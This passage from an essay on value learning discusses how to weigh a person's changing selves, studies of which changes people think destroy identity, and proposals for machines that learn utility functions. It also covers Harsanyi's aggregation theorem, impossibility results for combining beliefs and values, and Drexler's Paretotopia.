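His example of Aneri shows how much can depend on the weights. She must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. Conservation work has a utility of 6 for her, and her values would not change if she chose it. Life in the police has a utility of only 2 for her past and present selves, because they dislike the conformity it requires. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and as a police officer she would come to give that life a utility of 18. If *w* is the weight of her future self and all the weights add up to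 1, the police job scores

2(1 − *w*) + 18*w* = 2 + 16*w*

| Weight of her future self | Police | Conservation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6 | Conservation |
| 1/4 | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| 1/3 | 7.3 | 6 | Police |
| 2/3 | 12.7 | 6 | Police |

Aneri should join the police if she gives her past, present and future selves equal weight, or if she counts every year of her life equally and most of it lies ahead. If she gives her future self a weight of only 0.1, she should choose conservation. An observer who knew the utilities of all these selves, but not their weights, would not know which job to recommend.

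The comparison also assumes that every self's utilities are on the same scale. If the future police officer's 18 were worth 9 on present Aneri's scale, the weight at which the police job becomes the better choice would rise from 1/4 to 4/7. Averaging lets a benefit to the police officer make up for a loss to her younger self. In *Comments*, Parfit (1986) treats compensation between different times in one life as at least as problematic as compensation between different people.

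Pettigrew bases the weights partly on how closely the selves are connected, so even a past self can get some weight. In his example, Blandine practised music for years, and also studied hard so that she would have other ways to earn a living. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study physics. Her earlier self's sacrifices won her a university place, so Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably consider that self's wishes when friends invite her to join a band.

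He also gives more weight to selves whose values are close to the present self's. Otherwise people could too easily justify adopting whatever values are simplest to satisfy. For example, someone living under an oppressive government might do better by learning to like it than by trying to reform it. Fixed weights would also give an extreme future self too much influence. If Aneri would come to give police work a utility of 66 instead of 18, a weight of just over 1/16 would be enough to make her join. She need not join if her future self's weight falls as its values move away from hers.

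An observer must first establish that someone's values have changed. Pettigrew imagines Bill, a lifelong atheist who asks for a priest on his deathbed. He thinks Bill still has his old values and that terror is interfering with his ability to act on them. Brenda's values really have changed. She converts while visiting the Vatican, is fatally injured on the way home and also asks for a priest. An observer who saw only the two requests couldn't tell which person had changed and which was making a mistake by their own standards.

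### Which changes people think destroy identity

Psychologists have asked people which changes would make someone a different person. In one experiment from *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) told 148 Americans about Jim, who receives new brain tissue after a car accident. Each participant read one version of the story and rated the claim that the patient was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when his mind was unchanged, 2.7 when he could no longer recognize objects and 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or all his desires. It was 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience.

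In another experiment, 209 people rated how much someone would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait. In a later experiment, 79 people rated how much various changes would alter the true self of a friend they hadn't seen for 40 years. The scale ran from 0% (no change) to 100% (a complete change).

| Kind of trait | Pill | Old friend |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 61% | 62% |
| Personality | 52% | 45% |
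| Desires and preferences | 40% | 31% |
| Memories | 39% | 36% |
| Perception | 38% | 30% |

Strohminger and Nichols also asked 118 people which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation. Participants chose honesty in 89% of the pairs that included it, and creativity, the most popular trait unrelated to morality, in 47%. People who didn't believe in reincarnation gave similar answers. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral changes, whether good or bad, disrupted judgements of identity more than memory loss did.

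These results suggest that most people would think Ruth was still herself if she came to prefer free time to money. They might not say the same of the Russian, who lost a moral ideal. But Heiphetz (2018) reports that adults expect a person to change more if she loses a widely shared moral belief, such as one about murder, than a controversial one, such as one about abortion. Socialism is a controversial ideal, so people might think that losing it changed him less than losing a widely shared one would have.

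Strohminger and Nichols say they are describing ordinary beliefs about identity. Those beliefs could be mistaken, as popular beliefs about physics often are. The answers may also be about something other than survival. People say that a friend has been "a different woman" since she retired, but they still expect her to pay her old debts. Even when Jim had lost his conscience, the average answer was less than one point beyond neutral. Whatever people think about who survives, it doesn't follow that a survivor should be bound by her earlier values.

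### Starting from the person as he now is

Shah suggested a way around the objection. A machine could put him through simulated futures as he is now, with all his real memories, and infer his utility function from what he did in them. It would treat everything that has happened to him so far as part of who he is, so it would not have to consider how he would have turned out with a different childhood. Another commenter, who thought he would have had different values if he had read certain authors in a different order, saw that this would deal with his case.

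Shah acknowledged that some people would find the present an arbitrary place to start. A machine that met the Russian at 25 would have started from a socialist's values, and one that met him at 50 from a landowner's. The young man may have special reason to follow his current values while he is choosing, but that doesn't show that a machine should keep serving them once he has changed.

Shah thinks the larger problem is that a person's future values are also unsettled. Their goals may depend on which of two convincing moral arguments they hear. If the machine runs 1,000 futures for Ruth, and she ends up caring most about free time in 700 and about pay in 300, it has learned a distribution of values from one person. The commenter hoped that his futures would cluster around what he already considered most important. If they did, the starting point would determine most of the answer, but nobody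 in the discussion had evidence that they would.

Korsgaard's distinction also applies to the method. In some of these futures, Ruth might reflect on new experiences and change her own mind. But if the false memories caused most of the change, the machine would be acting like the surgeon who alters a patient's character, and its results would show what someone could turn Ruth into rather than how she would develop.

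### Letting people choose how they will develop

Wei Dai proposed learning in two stages. The machine would first learn only how people want their lives to go while they work out what they value. They might want a safe place to think, conversations with other people and help with philosophical problems, without anything pushing them strongly towards particular conclusions. The machine would then work out which future lives fit those wishes and learn the full utility function only from those lives.

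This proposal explains better than Shah's why a later self should have authority. If Ruth chose the conditions under which her values developed, she has some reason to accept the result, and Korsgaard would probably count the change as Ruth's own. A version of Ruth that an advertiser had manipulated would not have that authority.

Shah replied that the proposal assumes people are right about how they want their lives to go, even if they are wrong about everything else. But they might be wrong about that too, and say they want to be free from manipulation when they would be better off letting the machine argue with them about their values. Dai agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go. He said he would want protection from a machine's arguments only because he didn't know how to let it influence him safely. Shah thought the result might still be close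 enough to the truth to lead to a great future.

The proposal also gives the present self a lot of power. The young Russian might ask for a life among other socialists, where his ideals would be unlikely to fade. The machine would then learn only from lives in which he remained a socialist, and the landowner he would otherwise have become would have no influence. Other people might ask for conditions that let them change their minds. Their preferred lives could then lead them to different values, and the machine would still have to decide how much weight to give each life.

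### Counting person-stages

The commenter who proposed the 2018 conjecture responded by giving up on finding one function and settling for the population's distribution of values. To learn this distribution, an observer can treat the population as a collection of person-stages, each of which is a person during one period of life. Ruth at 30 and Ruth at 60 are two entries in the collection, and the observer doesn't have to decide whether they are the same person.

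A survey of everyone's present values already works this way, and Parfit and Korsgaard could accept the same results. To tell torn workers from workers with fixed habits, the observer must still link at least two choices that the same worker made before her values changed, but a name and a payroll number are enough to link them.

Shah answered that this conceded his point, because he used "the true utility function" to mean a single function that leads to the best outcome when a machine maximizes it. An observer who doesn't combine the values still has to decide what to count. Suppose everyone at a firm works there for 40 years and starts out caring most about pay. After ten years, 80% become parents and care most about free time from then on. The other 20% never have children and keep caring most about pay, but their values would have changed in the same way if they had become parents.

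| What the observer counts | Share who care most about pay |
|---|---|
| Each worker's values at the start of the career | 100% |
| Each set of values a worker ever holds, once | 56% |
| Every year of every career | 40% |
| Each worker's values at the end of the career | 20% |
| Every year of two possible careers for each worker, one with children and one without, weighted equally | 63% |

The observer has made no mistake in any of these rows. A survey of the current workforce would also give 40% if workers' ages were spread evenly, but a higher figure at a firm with mostly young workers. To count each set of values once, the observer must say when one set ends and another begins, which is hard if values change gradually. Counting years avoids this but gives more weight to people who live longer. The observer must also decide whether to include stages such as Bill's last hour.

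The original objection was about lives that never happened, which the observer could leave out. The distribution would then depend partly on accidents and partly on the choices of anyone with power over people's lives. If the firm made it so hard to raise a family that only 40% of its workers had children, the share of working years in which people cared most about pay would rise from 40% to 70%. Including unlived lives would reduce this influence, but the observer would need to decide which of them were possible and how much each should count. The equal weights in the last row of the table are only one choice. If he asked the workers to choose the weights, he would first have to decide whether to ask them before or after they had children.

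## What knowing the distribution of values would let anyone decide

The commenter in the 2018 discussion proposed learning the distribution of people's values, and Shah asked what a machine that knew that distribution should optimize. The commenter thought the question was important but fundamentally hard, because nobody can satisfy opposite preferences or give everyone the largest share of a limited resource.

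A distribution of values describes what people want, but choosing for them also requires a rule. Suppose 60% of a firm's workers have Ruth's values and 40% have Sam's, and the firm must make everyone the same offer, either a 5% pay rise or four free hours a week. Workers like Ruth score the pay rise at 5 and the free hours at 2, and workers like Sam score the pay rise at 5 and the free hours at 12.

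| Rule | 5% pay rise | Four free hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count votes | 60% | 40% | Pay rise |
| Average everyone's scores | 5 | 6 | Free hours |
| Look only at the lowest score | 5 | 2 | Pay rise |

Two managers who knew the distribution exactly could therefore make different offers without disagreeing about any fact. The firm would not need a rule if it could let each worker choose, but some decisions, such as when a factory closes, have to be the same for everyone.

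### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up people's utilities, which *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains without much mathematics. Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks risky options by expected utility, as does the group. He also assumed the Pareto principle, under which the group finds one option at least as good as another if every member does, and better if at least one member also finds it better. He proved that the group must then rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

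To see why, suppose the firm might give Ruth a bonus and Sam a holiday, and each cares only about their own reward. In one plan, a coin toss decides whether both get their rewards or neither does. In another, heads gives Ruth her bonus and tails gives Sam his holiday. Each has a 50% chance of a reward under either plan, so both are indifferent between the plans, and the group must be too. If W is the group's utility,

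½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(only Ruth) + ½W(only Sam)

Setting W(neither) to zero gives W(both) = W(only Ruth) + W(only Sam). When only Ruth's reward varies, the group must rank the possibilities as she does, so its utility must be a fixed multiple of hers. The same is true of Sam, and these two multiples are the weights.

Someone who cares about equality might reject the first step, because the first plan always treats Ruth and Sam alike while the second always leaves one of them with nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but not for risky ones, and that others reject the assumption that a group should follow expected utility theory.

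If a group's utility function respects unanimity only approximately, it must still be close to a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if the function violates the Pareto conditions by at most some amount, it differs from a weighted sum by at most half that amount.

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In the example, Ruth and Sam both believe the coin is fair. If Ruth thought heads had a 90% chance and Sam thought tails did, both would prefer the second plan.

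### What the weights rest on

Harsanyi's theorem shows that weights must exist but does not determine them. Ruth's weight is the group's judgement of how good it would be for her to get her best outcome while Sam gets his worst. Nobody can find that weight by studying Ruth's choices or Sam's.

People's utilities must be on a common scale before giving everyone a weight of 1 can settle what to do. If all of Sam's scores are halved, the expected utilities of his options halve too, so the new scores still predict every choice he makes. But if the scores of all workers like Sam are halved, the pay rise averages 4 and the free hours average 3.6, so the firm should now offer the pay rise. Pettigrew's method of weighing the different stages of one person's life needs a common scale for the same reason.

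One solution is to rescale everyone's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. With only two offers, this gives the same result as a vote, and the pay rise wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Suppose the firm adds a third offer, the four-day week with a 20% pay cut, which workers like Ruth score at −16 and workers like Sam score at 4. Both groups rank it last, so it becomes the new 0 on each worker's scale. Workers like Ruth now give the pay rise 1 and the free hours 0.86, while workers like Sam give them 0.125 and 1. As a result, the free hours win by 0.91 to 0.65. Adding an option can also change which of the others wins under the Borda count.

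The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem only shows how to represent a group's preferences and has little ethical importance. A utility function that describes someone's choices between risky options might not measure how well off she is. For instance, a worker might refuse a gamble on her pay because she dislikes risk, even if each extra pound would benefit her as much as the last.

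Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by starting from a utilitarian ranking that orders riskless options by the sum of individual utilities. They show that anyone who starts there and meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank options by a weighted version of that sum. The theorem is therefore relevant to people who already think they can add up different people's utilities. It doesn't help an observer who has only a record of choices work out how much an hour off for Sam should count against extra pay for Ruth.

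Other evidence might help, such as how longer hours affect different workers' health. But even a perfect measure of well-being would not establish that everyone's well-being should count equally. That is a moral claim, and someone who thinks the worst-off deserve priority could accept all the measurements and still reject the claim.

### When people also disagree about the facts

Suppose the firm proposes a new shift system. Ruth wants more overtime and thinks there is an 80% chance the system will bring it. Sam wants more free time and thinks there is an 80% chance the system will bring free time instead. Both give the present system a score of 1.

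| | Probability of overtime | Score for overtime | Score for free time | Expected score of new system | Score of present system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.8 | 10 | −10 | 6 | 1 |
| Sam | 0.2 | −10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Averages of the first three columns | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both members prefer the new system, but a group that averages their probabilities and utilities separately will keep the present one. Giving Ruth a weight of 0.8 for both beliefs and utilities would fix this case, because the new system would then score about 2.2. But if both members scored the present system at 5, they would still prefer the new one, and even with these weights the group would again keep the present one. As the present system's score approaches 6, the group can follow their shared preference only by taking almost all its beliefs and utilities from the same person.

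Several theorems show that this problem is general. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, assume that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values. They also require the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when every member prefers the same alternative. They prove that the group's beliefs must then always be those of one member. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish (1989) found a similar conflict for two Bayesians.

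*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) considers groups that follow Savage's theory of rational choice. If the group must prefer an option only when every member strictly prefers it, the solutions are dictatorial under certain technical conditions. If the group must also prefer an option when some members strictly prefer it and the rest are indifferent, there is no solution. Dictatorship fails this stronger requirement because the group is indifferent whenever the dictator is, even if everyone else has a preference. Other solutions may exist when the technical conditions fail because some members' beliefs or utilities are mixtures of the others'.

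The group could instead average its members' expected utilities. The new system would then score 6 and the present one 1, so the group would choose the new system, as Ruth and Sam want. But the new system's possible results are overtime and free time, and each has an average score of 0. The group would be choosing a gamble even though it prefers the present system to every possible result.

Learning the facts would remove the conflict between coherence and unanimity, but not the disagreement about values. If Ruth and Sam agreed that both results were equally likely, each would give the new system an expected score of 0 and oppose it. If they agreed that overtime had an 80% chance, Ruth would support the system and Sam would oppose it. Harsanyi's theorem would apply once they agreed on the probabilities, but someone would still have to choose how much weight to give each person's values.

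### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Ruth and Sam each support the new system only because they expect something the other thinks is unlikely, so it isn't obvious that a group should respect their agreement. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, in which one will die. Each gives winning a utility of 1, losing −5 and not fighting 0. A man with these utilities wants the duel only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than 5/6. If each thinks his chance is 85%, his expected utility is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, so both choose to fight.

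The two duelists' probabilities of winning add up to 170%, so they can't both be right. Averaging their utilities gives the duel a score of −2 whoever wins. If they shared the same probabilities, whatever those were, at least one of them would back down. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the men's agreement is not a good reason for society to prefer the duel, though they do not claim that society should stop it.

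In an earlier draft from 2001, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler also described Mary, who likes coffee and chooses a cup she thinks contains it. Everyone else is convinced that it contains tea. Nobody else cares which cup she drinks, so by the Pareto principle, society should prefer the cup she chose, even though everyone else thinks she will dislike it.

Their remedy applies the principle only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If all the members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities. The group can then coherently reject the duel or the new shift system. The condition alone does not fix the weights, so one person could have all the weight.

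Averaging beliefs can also throw away evidence. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives an example in which two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it privately and put it back. Suppose 10% of the balls are white and both people draw a white one. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other also drew white, and so a 10% chance that the total number of white draws is even. Any average of their beliefs is also 10%. But someone who hears both figures can work out that both balls were white, and that the total is therefore even, because a person who had drawn a black ball would have said 90%.

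*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related criticism of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's remedy. The remedy can require a group to follow a shared preference that its members would all give up if they pooled their private information, and a planner who knew enough about their beliefs to apply the remedy would also know enough to pool that information. Groups therefore have good reason to share evidence before they average their beliefs or utilities. But if members have the same evidence and different priors, they have no information to pool, and the weights for their beliefs need justification as much as the weights for their utilities.

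*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes that unanimity should count only if a single set of beliefs could justify everyone's preference. The duel fails this test. If Sam paid Ruth to work his Friday shift, that would pass, because he wants the time and she wants the money. The paper argues that people commonly accept trades based on different tastes because tastes can't be wrong, whereas a trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that somebody is mistaken.

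Mongin also argues that unanimity can be unpersuasive even when everyone agrees on the facts. In his example, everyone in a poor country knows that a bridge to a richer neighbour will end the country's traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. One group wants to end the old way of life but would prefer the poor not to benefit, because they might demand more political power. Another wants to help the poor but would prefer to keep the old way of life. Each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it doesn't, so both support the bridge.

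Mongin thinks a neutral observer has no reason to endorse the two groups' shared preference, because their reasons for it conflict. This example is less persuasive than the duel, because neither group would change its mind after hearing the other's reasons, and each would get a result it prefers to having no bridge. An observer might still refuse to count the first group's wish to keep the poor from power, but that would be a judgement about which values deserve weight.

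### Large gains for nearly everyone

The commenter's own answer to Shah was Paretotopia, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018) describes futures that nearly everyone would prefer to the present. Drexler expects AI automation to increase productive capacity enormously, and argues that this could make cooperation more attractive than fighting over shares.

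Suppose two countries each own half of the world's resources, and each values every doubling of its own resources equally. The table shows their gains and losses, measured in doublings, if total resources grow by 50% or a thousandfold.

| Outcome for a country | 50% growth | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| It gets an equal share | 0.6 | 10.0 |
| It takes 90% | 1.4 | 10.8 |
| It is left with 10% | −1.7 | 7.6 |

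A country whose share of the total falls from half to 10% is much worse off than before if the total grows by 50%, but has 200 times what it started with if the total grows a thousandfold.

On this measure, growth increases what a greedy country could lose but does not reduce the reward for greed, since taking 90% instead of half is worth about 0.8 of a doubling in both cases. If a failed attempt to take 90% would leave the country with only its original resources, it should try after 50% growth if its chance of success is above 41%, but after thousandfold growth only if its chance is above 92%. A later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, adds that most people would care more about going from $100,000 to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million, although the logarithmic formula treats these gains as equal. If so, growth also reduces the reward for greed.

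The argument depends on what people believe. Drexler wants governments to make plans before the growth arrives, because they don't yet take the possibility seriously. But two governments could both welcome rapid growth because each is 85% sure that it will dominate the other. Their agreement would then resemble the duel, and might end once they learned the facts.

Knowing the distribution of values would help people find options that nearly everyone prefers to the present. At Ruth and Sam's firm, a 30% pay rise with two free hours would score 31 for Ruth and 36 for Sam, while a 10% rise with 20 free hours would score 20 and 70. Either package is far better for each of them than the firm's original offers. But Ruth prefers the first and Sam the second, so choosing one again requires weights.

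Growth also does less for people who want things that others can't also have. The later article acknowledges that people care about their rank, and that the value some people place on power over others remains a problem. It claims that countries with unequal resources could still defend themselves securely, but leaves a full analysis of security for later work. In Mongin's example, the group that feared that the poor would gain political power might like the bridge less if it made the poor rich.

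Growth also cannot satisfy people who want opposite rules for everyone. Suppose some workers want the firm to close on Sundays because they think Sunday work is wrong, and others want it to stay open. A richer firm could offer the losing side more pay or longer holidays, and some might accept this as fair compensation. But a worker who objects on principle to anyone working on Sundays might refuse any amount.
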